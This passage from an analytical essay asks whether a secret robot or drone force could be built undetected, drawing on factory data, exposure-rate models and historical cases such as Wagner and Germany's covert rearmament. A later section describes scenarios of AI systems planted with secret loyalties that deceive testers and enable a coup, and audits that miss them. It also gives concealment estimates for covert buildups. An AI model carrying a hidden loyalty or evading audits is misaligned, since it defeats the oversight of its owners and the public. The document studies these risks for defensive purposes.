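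Actual sales are a firmer basis. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, sold 23,037 four-legged robots and 5,215 humanoids in 2025, according to its share prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026). In September 2025 it was renting about 36,700 square metres in Hangzhou for production, research and offices.

For comparison with a much larger machine, Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon's subsidiary Zoox opened a plant of about 20,400 square metres that could eventually assemble more than 10,000 self-driving taxis a year.

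| Site | Floor area (m²) | Machines a year | m² per yearly machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabuga, assembly halls | 117,600 | 66,000 reported | 1.8 |
| Alabuga, all measured halls and warehouses | 323,000 | 66,000 reported | 4.9 |
| UBTECH | 14,000 | 10,000 planned | 1.4 |
| EngineAI | 12,000 | About 10,000 planned | 1.2 |
| 1X, Hayward | 5,388 | Up to 10,000 planned | 0.5 |
| Unitree | 36,700 | 28,252 sold | 1.3 |
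| Zoox | 20,400 | 10,000 planned | 2.0 |

The ratios are surprisingly close for machines that range from robot dogs to taxis. One likely reason is that final assembly takes little room when other companies make the parts. Unitree, for example, pays outside firms for machining, moulding and motor winding. For a rough estimate, 1 to 5 square metres of floor space per machine built each year seems reasonable, though this omits most suppliers' floor space.

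### Workers, power and storage

Labour varies much more than floor space. If 1X reached 10,000 robots a year with its staff of about 200, it would make 50 per worker. Unitree spent 54 million yuan on direct labour in 2025. If each worker cost 120,000 yuan, it had about 450 production workers, who each made about 60 robots. Alabuga has housing for about 20,000 people. If all of them built drones, each would make only 3.3 a year, but Alabuga also makes engines, and some residents may have other jobs.

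Unitree used 2.7 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first nine months of 2025, an average of about 415 kilowatts, or 11 watts per square metre. The guess of 100 watts per square metre for the hypothetical drone hall therefore looks high, even allowing for idle nights and weekends.

Storage matters more for a secret force than for an ordinary manufacturer, because the machines pile up until the builder uses them. Even at Alabuga, where Russia sends the drones it builds to the front, two groups of warehouses cover 123,400 square metres, slightly more than the assembly halls.

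The estimates below assume a year of production, with 200 kilograms and 3 square metres of storage for each long-range drone, 70 kilograms and 1 square metre for each ground robot, and as little as 5 kilograms and 0.1 square metres for each small drone.

| | Surprise strike | Capital for some days | Country of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100–1,000 | 5,000–20,000 | 100,000–400,000 |
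| Production floor (m²) | 100–5,000 | 5,000–100,000 | 100,000–2 million |
| Workers | 2–300 | 80–6,000 | 1,700–120,000 |
| Power | 1–500 kW | 0.05–10 MW | 1–200 MW |
| Finished machines, in 20-tonne loads | 1–10 | 2–70 | 350–1,400 |
| Storage (m²) | 300–3,000 | 500–20,000 | 100,000–400,000 |

The lowest figures, two people in a small room, are not realistic. A long-range drone programme needs more people than that for design, testing and management, however few machines it makes. The highest figures are also unlikely, because they combine the largest force with the least efficient factory.

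### What observers could notice

Nobody has published a detection threshold for drone factories, so the nearest comparisons come from other searches. The American SMART programme looked for building sites of more than 8,000 square metres. The Federation of American Scientists focused on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. In the CIA's study of the Urals, a 1 per cent error in regional generating capacity would have hidden 65 megawatts.

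A strike force falls below all of these thresholds. A force for holding a capital could exceed the construction threshold, but only if the builder put up new buildings, and its power use would stay well below the other two. The whole 1X factory is smaller than the sites SMART looked for. The company says it set up the factory in three months, after receiving its final permits in January, so the local permit office had a record of it before satellite images could have shown much.

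Floor area alone would make a force for holding a country conspicuous. The force would also distort the market for parts. Even at Unitree's average production cost for a humanoid, about 61,000 yuan, 100,000 robots would cost 6.1 billion yuan, or a little under $1 billion. Suppliers, banks and tax officials would have reason to notice a customer of that size.

That protection may weaken as the civilian industry grows. Unitree sold 412 humanoids in 2024, so a secret order for 10,000 would have been 24 times its sales that year, but only about twice its sales in 2025. 1X aims to make more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and at that rate it could make 10,000 in about five weeks. Hyundai plans to make 30,000 a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). Companies often miss such targets, but analysts who look for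 unusual purchases would still need to keep revising what counts as unusual.

### One plant or twenty workshops

The exposure-rate model gives a rough chance that projects with these footprints would stay hidden. The four concealed state programmes suggested a rate of about 0.1 a year, which gave the hypothetical eighteen-month plant an 86 per cent chance. Alabuga's ten months, treated as an average, would imply a rate of 1.2 a year and a 17 per cent chance. A rate of 0.46 would give the plant an even chance.

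A larger force should take longer to build and be exposed at a higher rate. If a force large enough to hold a country took three years to build and had Alabuga's exposure rate, its chance of staying hidden would be about 3 per cent. A strike force that took six months to build and had the lower exposure rate would have a 95 per cent chance. The sceptical argument is therefore much stronger against a secret occupying army than against a secret strike force.

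Splitting a plant into twenty workshops helps hide the work only if each workshop has less than a twentieth of the plant's exposure rate, and deliveries between them would make that harder to achieve. If each had a tenth of the plant's rate, the combined rate would double to 0.92 a year. The chance that all twenty stayed hidden for eighteen months would then be 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the single plant.

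### Fewer workers and faster production

Automation reduces the number of people who might talk. The table shows the chance that the buildup stays hidden until the force is ready, assuming that outsiders discover the plant at a rate of 0.2 a year and that insiders leak at the higher of Grimes's two rates, the one from the FBI case.

| People who know | 18 months | 9 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
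| 2,430, as planned at Alabuga | 38% | 61% | 85% |
| 200 | 69% | 83% | 94% |
| 10 | 74% | 86% | 95% |

Most of the gain in secrecy comes from the first cut in staff. Below 200 people, the main risk is discovery by outsiders, so removing more workers changes little. At Grimes's lower leak rate, even 2,430 people would have a 73 per cent chance of keeping the secret for eighteen months, so automation would hardly matter.

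Robots also can't yet replace most factory workers. UBTECH's robots stack pallets and move materials beside human staff, and Oitzman reports that 1X's robots stock parts. Hyundai expects its Atlas robots to learn to assemble vehicle components by 2030.

Fully automating assembly would still leave witnesses elsewhere in the supply chain. Materials made up 82 per cent of Unitree's production costs in 2025, and direct labour only 8 per cent. A company could make more of its own parts, as 1X does with motors and batteries, but it would need more machinery. Even 1X still depends on Nvidia for the computer in every robot.

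Faster production helps a builder stay hidden only if it comes from better methods. A company that doubles the size of its plant to halve the build time may also double its exposure rate, leaving its chance of staying hidden unchanged. Longer shifts or faster machines would shorten the work without adding floor space, though deliveries and power use would still rise.

### A civilian fleet turned to force

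A company that openly builds robots for customers has almost no secret industry for investigators to find. 1X, for example, took orders for 10,000 household robots in five days and published pictures of its production line. Satellite images, permits and sales records would confirm that such a company makes robots, which is already public knowledge.

In a scenario from Forethought, the chief executive of such a company has its robots make an army of tiny drones when officials move to split up the business. A production line running continuously and finishing one drone every ten minutes would take 69 days to make 10,000, and five lines would take two weeks.

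The comparison below assumes that conversion takes a month and that, per unit of time, observers are six times as likely to notice it as to notice the secret plant. The last column gives the chance that they notice at least six months before the force is ready.

| Route | Secret period | Exposure rate per year | Stays hidden throughout | Six months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret plant | 18 months | 0.46 | 50% | 37% |
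| Twenty workshops | 18 months | 0.92 | 25% | 60% |
| Converted civilian fleet | 1 month | 2.76 | 79% | 0% |

The zero follows from the assumptions, since nobody can get six months' warning of something that takes one month. Even the 126 days that Japanese police took to search Aum Shinrikyo's compound would be too long. The plotters would also have to keep their intentions secret for years beforehand, but even at Grimes's higher rate, ten people would have about a 99 per cent chance of doing so. That figure is probably too high for people planning a coup, because they have more to confess than most people.

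Conversion would be harder than the table suggests. A household robot designed to be safe around a family would make a poor soldier, and customers' robots are scattered across thousands of homes. The company would also need weapons, which can be hard to make. Aum Shinrikyo set out to make 1,000 rifles and completed only one. Stocks of weapons or explosives are therefore one of the few physical signs that would distinguish a planned takeover from an ordinary robot business.

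Officials would also need to know who controls the fleet, including who can send commands or new software to all of it, whether anyone else must approve them, and whether a robot's owner can switch it off. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments oversee the development of AI-enabled weapons. A company with only civilian robots could comply with both rules until it began converting them to military use, so a limit on how many machines one person can command would cover more cases.

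Even if inspectors could rule out a hidden loyalty to the company's chief executive in the robots' current software, they would have to check each update before the robots installed it. A factory takes months to build, but a company can update thousands of robots overnight.

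## Private armies and factions that control the state's own watchers

Officials may know everything about a robot fleet except whom it will obey. Rulers with private armies have faced the same problem. Russia's government paid for the Wagner Group and knew where its fighters were, yet they marched on Moscow in June 2023. A faction inside a government can also build a force with public money and use the state's own secrecy rules to stop other officials from asking about it.

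### Wagner and the Rapid Support Forces

Yevgeny Prigozhin was a former convict who met Putin through his restaurant in St Petersburg and then won government catering contracts. He founded the Wagner Group in 2014, according to ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin*. Its men fought in eastern Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Russian law did not allow private armies, and officials denied any connection with Wagner, but the group did not stay secret for long. Fontanka, a St Petersburg news site, described its fighters in Syria in October 2015, and other journalists later traced its bases, casualties and finances. Prigozhin sued some of them, and admitted founding the group only in September 2022.

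By then he was touring Russian prisons and offering inmates a pardon in return for six months at the front. In January 2023 American officials estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 people in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts.

Putin ended the official denials three days after the mutiny. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* quotes him as saying that the state had fully funded Wagner, including 86.3 billion roubles in wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. The Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023) puts those payments at almost $1 billion. Putin also cited 110.2 billion roubles for insurance. Janes (2023) added 80 billion for army catering contracts and concluded that Prigozhin had received more than 276 billion in all, though much of the wages and insurance presumably went to fighters and their families. Putin had a motive to make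 Wagner look dependent on him, but the wage figure is plausible. The 70.4 billion roubles of basic pay, divided among 40,000 men, comes to about 147,000 roubles a month each. Anyone who saw the payroll could have estimated the size of the force, but could not have learned from it what the men would do if Prigozhin and the Defence Ministry gave them different orders.

On 10 June 2023 Russia's defence ministry told private military companies that their members must sign contracts with it from July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. CNN (2023) reported that after this order Prigozhin seems to have decided to go ahead with a plan he already had. American agencies noticed the preparations quickly. Ukrainska Pravda's *US intelligence knew that Prigozhin was planning coup in Russia* (2023) reports that they saw Wagner amassing weapons and ammunition. Prigozhin had complained in public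 for months that the army was denying his men ammunition, which may have made a stockpile seem less likely. According to Deccan Herald's *US suspected Wagner boss was preparing to act against Russia*, American intelligence officers briefed the administration and defence officials on Wednesday 21 June and a few congressional leaders on Thursday, and the march began on Friday night.

The Americans did not know the date in advance, and they told very few people what they did know. CNN's sources said senior British officials heard about it but NATO as a whole did not.

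Russian officials had some warning too. Newser's *US intelligence saw Prigozhin plotting his move* reports that American agencies believed someone had told Putin more than 24 hours ahead. Russia's National Guard commander, Viktor Zolotov, said afterwards that people in Prigozhin's camp had leaked a plan to start between 22 and 25 June. But some of those who knew may have kept quiet. American officials told the New York Times that General Sergey Surovikin, the deputy commander of Russian forces in Ukraine, had known about the plot, and that other generals might have supported it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NYT* (2023) quotes one of the American officials as saying that Prigozhin would not have acted without expecting help from others in power.

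If Prigozhin expected help, he didn't get it. Wagner took the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without much resistance and shot down several aircraft. Its column came within a few hours' drive of Moscow before Prigozhin called it back on Saturday. By the following Tuesday, the security service had dropped the mutiny charges and Wagner was preparing to give its heavy equipment to the army, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2023). Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the revolt.

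Ukrainska Pravda reported that American intelligence believed Prigozhin had for some time been planning to challenge the military leadership, though his final aim was unclear. Closer surveillance might therefore have revealed his intentions earlier. The force he needed had existed for at least a year, and the Russian government, which was paying for it, knew about it.

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces followed a similar course with a worse result. President Omar al-Bashir created them in 2013 from militias that had fought for the government in Darfur, partly as a counterweight to his own army. In April 2019 their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, joined the army in overthrowing him. The two forces then shared power until they quarrelled over how soon the army would absorb Dagalo's men, and they went to war in April 2023. By then, estimates of the Rapid Support Forces' strength reached about 100,000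 fighters. As in Russia, everyone knew the force existed, and the fighting followed an attempt to bring it under regular command.

### The German army's sites in Russia

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany to enforce the limits, so General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, looked for somewhere they could not go. The Soviet government also disliked the treaty, and it wanted German capital and expertise.

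According to Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, the German army set up a secret office, Special Group Russia, in 1921 to find German firms willing to work in the Soviet Union. From March 1922 it put money into some of their projects, including a big aircraft works at Fili, outside Moscow, and a chemical weapons complex near Samara. In 1925 it leased an airfield at Lipetsk, where German pilots trained and German manufacturers tested forbidden prototypes. A joint poison gas programme followed in 1926. The German chemists who tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft travelled to Russia as employees of a Society for Agricultural Products.

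The army had to get the money for all this from a budget that parliament had to approve. Speidel (1953) explains how it did so in *Reichswehr und Rote Armee*. He was one of the few officers who worked on the programme, from 1927 to 1933, and he wrote from memory because the army had routinely destroyed most of the documents.

Each year, before the Defence Ministry presented its budget, officials moved the illegal projects to a separate "blue budget", which they defended only before cabinet members and a few chosen deputies on the budget committee. In the version for the full parliament, they replaced these projects with invented items, each with a plausible justification. After parliament approved the money, officials separated out the blue-budget funds and gave them to the departments that ran the secret work.

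The secret air programme cost about 10 million marks a year, including 2 million for Lipetsk. The defence budget was roughly 700 million marks a year by the later 1920s, so a deputy who read it closely would have had to find a discrepancy of 1 to 2 per cent, spread over items that all looked reasonable. The first hundred or so fighter aircraft appeared in neither budget. The army bought them from the Dutch firm Fokker with money left over from a fund for resistance to the French occupation of the Ruhr.

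An auditor might have found the false items, but the army had let an official of the national audit office in on the secret, along with the budget specialists of two parties. One of those parties was the Social Democrats, the programme's loudest critics. Including these few people required little of the army and made the bodies that were supposed to check it much less likely to object.

Historians disagree about how much the government knew. Johnson's *Sowing the Wind*, in War on the Rocks, calls it "largely ignorant" of the army's work in Russia. The editor who introduced Speidel's article was certain that the chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers of the period all knew of the military cooperation. Much of his evidence came from interviews with former generals, who had reason to spread the blame, but he also cites an American historian who had seen the German files and found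 that Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister, knew. The ministers probably knew that the army was cooperating with Moscow and preferred not to learn the details.

Most Germans thought the army's secrecy had a respectable purpose, because the Allies would have objected to what it was doing. The secrecy also kept the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, from controlling the army. A deputy who wanted to restore that control had to reveal the army's activities to the Allies too, and his opponents could then call him a traitor.

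### How the secret came out in 1926

The leak came from an aggrieved supplier, the aircraft maker Junkers, which had lost a lot of money at Fili. Its owner gave details of the arrangement to members of the Reichstag. Johnson dates this to December 1926. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, a hostile left-wing pamphlet of the time, claims that the Junkers memorandum had been available for nine months by then. If so, several politicians had known the main facts for most of the year without making them public.

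According to The Press's *Secret Armaments* (1926), another warning had come in April, when the Daily Mail's Berlin correspondent published a confidential memorandum that German peace societies had prepared for the Reichstag. It concerned the Steel Helmets, a nationalist veterans' movement that supposedly had artillery and machine guns and was training to fight alongside the army.

On 3 December the Manchester Guardian published the Junkers story under the headline "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany". Its correspondent, Frederick Voigt, described the aircraft works, plans for poison gas plants, and officers who travelled on false passports. According to Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), an extract from a history by Frank McDonough, the Social Democrats' newspaper, Vorwärts, reprinted the revelations on 9 December. The party also heard from dockers at Stettin,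 on the Baltic, who had watched freighters bring in Russian artillery shells and had received extra pay to keep quiet.

A week later Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, put the case to the Reichstag, where he had immunity from prosecution. He accused the army of becoming a "state within a state" and named four ships that had brought shells from Leningrad that autumn, according to a cable printed in the Taranaki Daily News as *Crisis in Reichstag* (1926). The nationalists shouted "traitor" and walked out. The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, said these were past events that the government had not had time to investigate. A Communist deputy, whose party could hardly admit that Moscow was arming the German right, denied that the army had any dealings with Russia.

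Marx's government lost a vote of confidence the next day by 249 to 171. The nationalists had voted with the Social Democrats because they wanted to join the next cabinet. They succeeded, and Otto Gessler, the defence minister whom Scheidemann had wanted to remove, stayed in office. The speech had also turned moderate parties against the Social Democrats, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1926*. Lipetsk grew quickly from 1927, and nearly 1,000 Germans lived there over the years. Hitler, not the Allies, ended the work in 1933, partly out of hostility to the Soviet Union and partly because he no longer saw a need to hide rearmament.

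Deputies kept finding out more. In October 1928 a Social Democrat gave Vorwärts the key to the code the army and Junkers had used in their letters. In the code, the ministry was "the special group", Junkers was "the firm N.N." and aeroplanes were "cases", according to *Germany and the Soviet*. But disclosure became more dangerous. In 1929 the Berlin weekly Die Weltbühne published an article on the army's secret aviation work. Two years later Germany's highest court sentenced the weekly's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and the article's author to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets.

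### A film company and an Italian judge

The German navy had its own hidden projects. Captain Walther Lohmann of its transport department used secret funds to buy businesses ranging from banks to film companies and bacon factories, according to *German Spy Scheme*, a press report from 1930. Some served as cover for naval work, and others were supposed to earn money for it. In August 1927 a Berlin business journalist investigating the finances of Phoebus, one of the film companies, found that the navy was behind it.

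Lohmann's businesses cost Germany about £1 million, or some 20 million marks, as much as the secret air programme spent in two years. Their losses exposed them, as happened with the Junkers works. A Reichstag committee investigated, and Gessler finally resigned. Yet the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair* concludes that the cabinet hid the projects' real purpose. The press had found what looked like a financial scandal, so the government could treat it as one.

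Secret services have also hidden weapons from their own parliaments in peacetime. In 1956 Italy's military intelligence service agreed with the CIA to prepare a network, later known as Gladio, that would fight behind enemy lines if the Soviet Union invaded. The service recruited 622 people and buried arms at 139 sites. Some ministers knew, but parliament did not. In February 1972 police came across one of the caches near Trieste. The service dug up most of the others, and the public did not learn of the network.

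Felice Casson, an investigating judge in Venice, uncovered the network while investigating a car bomb that had killed three policemen in May 1972. Police officers had steered the original inquiry away from the culprits. In 1984 a neo-fascist who had confessed to the bombing told the courts about a secret armed organisation with links to the state. In 1990 the prime minister, Giulio Andreotti, let Casson search the intelligence service's archives, where he found the files on the network. Andreotti described it to parliament that October.

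It is still disputed whether anyone in Gladio had a part in terrorism inside Italy. The network was much too small to seize power. But it had stayed secret for 34 years, and the police had held physical evidence of it for 18 of those years. Its long secrecy fits the lower of Grimes's two leak rates far better than the higher.

### Which watchers a faction can control

| Secret | Who revealed it | Years hidden from the public |
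|---|---|---|
| German army's work in Russia | A supplier, dockers, a foreign newspaper and deputies | About 5 |
| Lohmann's businesses | A business journalist | About 4 |
| Gladio | An investigating judge | 34 |
| Wagner | Journalists | About 1½ |

The four secrets lasted about 44 years in total, which gives 0.09 discoveries per hidden year, close to the 0.1 for the concealed state weapons programmes. Without Gladio, which accounts for most of that time, the rate is about 0.3, and the hypothetical drone plant would have a 64 per cent chance of staying hidden for its eighteen months. Four cases are too few to support a precise figure, and these four are known only because someone revealed them.

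No supervisory body revealed the force to the public in any of these cases. A faction that controls an intelligence service can decide what the service investigates and which reports reach ministers. Classification limits who may ask questions and makes it a crime for officials to answer them. A faction that controls procurement can describe its purchases as something else, as happened with the blue budget. A regulator under its control can grant the permits and leave the site off the inspection list. These failures reinforce one another. For instance, an auditor who suspects a false entry usually has to ask the department that made it for the supporting papers, and the department can reply that they are secret.

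The drone plant has an even chance of staying hidden at an exposure rate of 0.46 a year. If government bodies accounted for half of that rate, a faction that controlled all of them would raise the chance to 71 per cent. The remaining risk comes from people the faction does not control.

Suppliers and business partners seem to be the most useful of these, because they can turn against the project for reasons other than conscience, as Junkers did when it wanted compensation. Staff are less reliable. The Stettin dockers took the money and talked anyway, but only after a newspaper had published the story, when talking was safer and someone wanted to listen.

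Courts can expose a secret programme or help to hide it. Casson could demand files that no journalist would have seen, but he needed the prime minister's consent to get them, and a less cooperative one might have refused. The German court that jailed Ossietzky protected the army's secret. A judge's independence from the government is therefore not enough to ensure exposure if the law treats disclosing an illegal programme the same as disclosing a legal one.

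Rival agencies help most when nobody has told them to ignore the activity. Because British customs officers did not know that ministers had relaxed the export rules, they prosecuted Matrix Churchill's executives. In Russia, the Defence Ministry had been trying to control Wagner for its own reasons, and its order of 10 June forced Prigozhin to act sooner than he might have chosen.

Foreign intelligence services are the hardest watchers for a faction to control, but they are also the least obliged to report what they find. The United States detected Prigozhin's preparations in time to warn Russia's public or government. It had good reasons not to, because it was arming Ukraine against Russia and a warning might have exposed its sources. A government that discovered a plot in a friendly country would be more likely to warn it, but would probably do so through the intelligence service it normally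 dealt with. If the faction controlled that service, the plotters would get the warning first.

German prosecutors could not close foreign newspapers. Voigt wrote for one in Manchester, and German newspapers and deputies could quote his articles. Parliamentary immunity gave Scheidemann similar protection. Both men depended on a political system in which opposition newspapers and parties still operated, and that system was gone by the spring of 1933.

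### Replacing the people who might refuse

The people who exposed or obstructed these forces had interests of their own. Forethought argues that AI could replace many such people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and their power to refuse orders has always limited what a leader can do. If AI systems did the same work and obeyed one person, that limit would disappear.

Forethought does not expect such obedience by default, because there will be pressure to make AI systems follow the law. But it describes how they might end up obedient anyway. In one scenario, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that stricter ethical rules would slow the work down. If no law forbids it, the AI engineers will then help give the next generation of systems a hidden purpose. In another, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis.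 They are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first.

Forethought's second concern is secret loyalties, its term for AI systems that appear to serve their owner while working for somebody else. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces most of a company's staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to build successors that are secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those successors build the next generation in the same way, and the company eventually supplies the systems that design or run the army's weapons. The army may test these systems thoroughly, but by then they may have been working for some time on how to pass. Testers would be at a particular disadvantage if the company's AI were much better than their own.

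The argument weakens the sceptical case about secret buildups but does not contradict it. A plotter who controlled the loyalties of a state's robots would not need a hidden factory, because the state would build the force openly and pay for it, as Russia paid for Wagner. Most of Forethought's routes to a military coup work this way, and only the secret build-out requires building an army without the authorities' knowledge.

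In the Wagner mutiny, Prigozhin apparently needed generals to join him and had to stop when they did not. He also had to tell enough people about the plan that some of them talked. Robots with a hidden loyalty would reduce both problems, though generals commanding human soldiers might still resist.

It is less clear that AI would have kept the German army's secret. Robots could have unloaded the shells at Stettin, and software could have written the false budget, but the leak came from a foreign journalist and the owner of a company that had lost money, neither of whom was on the army's staff.

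AI staff might be a stronger check than human staff. Forethought wants developers to train their systems to obey the law, to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and to keep records of what users ask them to do. A dockworker can forget what he saw or accept money to stay silent, but a system trained this way would refuse such requests from anyone and leave a log. Whether that happens depends on who decides how the systems are trained, and whether that person can later change the training without anyone else's agreement.

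### Outside suppliers, rivals and audits

One reply to Forethought is that even a fully automated company has to deal with outsiders. Unitree, for example, spends far more on materials than on labour. Every firm that sells motors or chips to a robot maker has accounts and employees that could reveal the sale, and some may have a grievance against the buyer. This dependence on suppliers protects much better against a secret factory than against a secret loyalty, because a supplier who delivers 40,000 motors knows about the order but not whom the finished machines will obey.

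Rivals with good AI of their own could also examine a competitor's products, defend government networks and notice suspicious behaviour. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country in which everyone had similar systems. It doubts that systems will stay similar, because the cost of training leading models may drive most developers out and a project that automates its own research could pull ahead. Governments might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. How well rivals can guard against a takeover therefore depends on how strong the competition remains, and governments have some influence over that.

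One way to use the competition is to buy military AI from several companies, as Forethought recommends. If each company's systems had an independent 10 per cent chance of carrying a secret loyalty, an army with one supplier would have a 10 per cent chance of being entirely compromised. With three equal suppliers, that chance would fall to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least a third of the force was compromised would rise to 27 per cent. Using three suppliers works well if the other two-thirds would fight back, but less well if a coup needs only a few battalions and a quick success, as Forethought says some coups have. The chances would not be independent if the suppliers had all used the same AI system to write their software.

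The remaining reply is that people can inspect AI systems in ways they cannot inspect a general's mind. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe four kinds of defence. Developers can secure the computers they build models on, check the training data and its origin, test the finished model and examine its internal workings, and monitor what it does in use to block harmful actions. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four seriously underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for the necessary research without government help.

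Early evidence suggests that detecting a secret loyalty in an AI model depends more on testers' access than on their effort. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that testers who could only question a model mostly missed a loyalty planted in it, while checks of its training data picked up harmful examples.

Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the training data, the model's internal workings, the code and its change history. The company under suspicion holds all of these, and its chief executive may be the suspect. Forethought suggests that if a company refuses to let outsiders see everything, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outside auditors work with less. That would be better than no audit, but the staff would be in much the same position as the audit official who knew about the blue budget. The company could also destroy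 its records, as the German army had done with most of its own by the time historians wanted to see them. Records that the company cannot alter, kept by someone it does not employ, would let outside auditors check the staff's work.

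## Why discovery often does not stop a buildup

Stopping a secret buildup after an auditor or analyst discovers it still requires a government that is willing to act. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND who later ran the US government's arms control agency, raised this problem when arms control experts were concentrating on how to detect secret nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it expected the consequences to outweigh what it gained by cheating. He made the same case in an essay, *After Detection* (1961).

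Iklé considered four kinds of consequence that a violator might face. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. The injured state might protest or impose sanctions, but it might not want to spoil its long-term policies over one violation. It could restore the military balance, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. Or it could go further and build up its forces until the violator was worse off than before.

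Restoring the military balance after a violation is a weak deterrent. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the violator gains if nobody notices or responds, and otherwise ends up roughly where it would have been without the treaty.

A simple calculation shows why the response matters so much. Let d be the chance of detection, r the chance that detected cheating meets an effective response, G the gain from cheating and C the cost of the punishment. Cheating pays on average if

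(1 − dr)G > drC

If the response only restores the balance, C is zero and cheating is worthwhile unless detection and response are both certain. If C is twice G, cheating is worthwhile whenever dr, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response, is below one-third. With a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 30 per cent chance of a response, dr is 0.27. Perfect detection would raise it only to 0.30, still below the threshold. With detection still at 90 per cent, a 40 per cent chance of a response would raise dr to 0.36, and cheating would no longer be worthwhile. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) also combines the chance of detection with the value of cheating to the violator.

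The injured state has reasons not to respond to a violation. Iklé wrote that deterring violations required a "double sacrifice", because the state had to pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race. A government that calls the evidence inconclusive avoids both and does not have to admit it is unwilling to respond.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, listed nine ways the world had changed since 1961, but concluded that the problem of what to do after detection had "changed hardly at all". The United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many with their own bodies for handling disputes. But most of the important agreements now had many members, and a state has little reason to punish cheating that does not threaten it. Middle Eastern governments, for example, had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme.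 Some unconvincing American accusations had also made allies distrust US evidence, though Roberts suspected that allies sometimes found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the violator. Few violators had returned to compliance without a change of regime.

### Germany and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, presents Koch, Scheber and Guthe's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) as a historical answer to Iklé's question. The study applies the same twelve questions to four cases. The questions include what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had accepted the agreement willingly, how easy the violation was to hide, how ambiguous it looked, who responded and with what penalties or inducements, and which side cared more about the outcome.

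The National Institute for Public Policy is hawkish. A collection it published in January 2026 includes papers on putting more nuclear warheads on American missiles and on the next steps in missile defence. The 2018 study expresses doubt that the treaty limiting missile defences did the United States much good. However, the study's case histories are detailed and don't always support its advice.

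After the First World War, Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time. German liaison officers obstructed them, and people at the sites nearly always knew about surprise visits in advance. The Allies got results mainly when they threatened to occupy territory, as in the summer of 1920, when Germany quickly met most of their demands. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany was still training volunteers, keeping excess equipment and rebuilding its general staff. Britain and France nevertheless signed the Locarno security pact with Germany in 1925 and withdrew troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1926. The inspectors left a year later, with most of the violations unresolved.

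Philipp Scheidemann told the German parliament about the army's secret work. According to Koch and colleagues, the Allies had long known everything in the speech except the cooperation with Russia, and the speech did not affect their plans. Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles was too harsh and worried more about communism and French dominance than about German violations. France cared more about the violations than Britain did but felt unable to act without it.

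Britain and France still held back after Germany stopped hiding its buildup. Hitler renounced the limits on Germany's military in March 1935, and three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent as large as its own. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France appeared ready to fight only if Britain joined. Koch and colleagues write that historians agree an Allied attack would have succeeded quickly, but the Allies greatly overestimated the German army.

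Of the four cases, only the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, ended in compliance without a war. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one further inside could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, facing north-east. One of its two main buildings eventually stood 82 metres high. Soviet officials had expected the Americans to find the radar sooner and to treat the violation as a technicality.

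The Soviet Union first claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, although it pointed towards the horizon. It later offered to mothball the site if the United States did the same with radars in Greenland and Britain, and then offered to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed without conditions.

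The United States never created a penalty specifically for the radar. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance an "essential prerequisite" for future agreements, but nine months later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper written during the dispute, cited the debate in Washington over how to respond as a reminder that detection does not guarantee swift action.

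Gorbachev's desire for better relations with the West and lower military spending probably mattered at least as much as American firmness in the decision to give up the radar, although Koch and colleagues give firmness most of the credit. The United States had been just as firm before Gorbachev took office, and they doubt that any of his predecessors would have given up the radar. Firmness still mattered, because a less patient government might have accepted one of the earlier offers.

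### North Korea and Iraq

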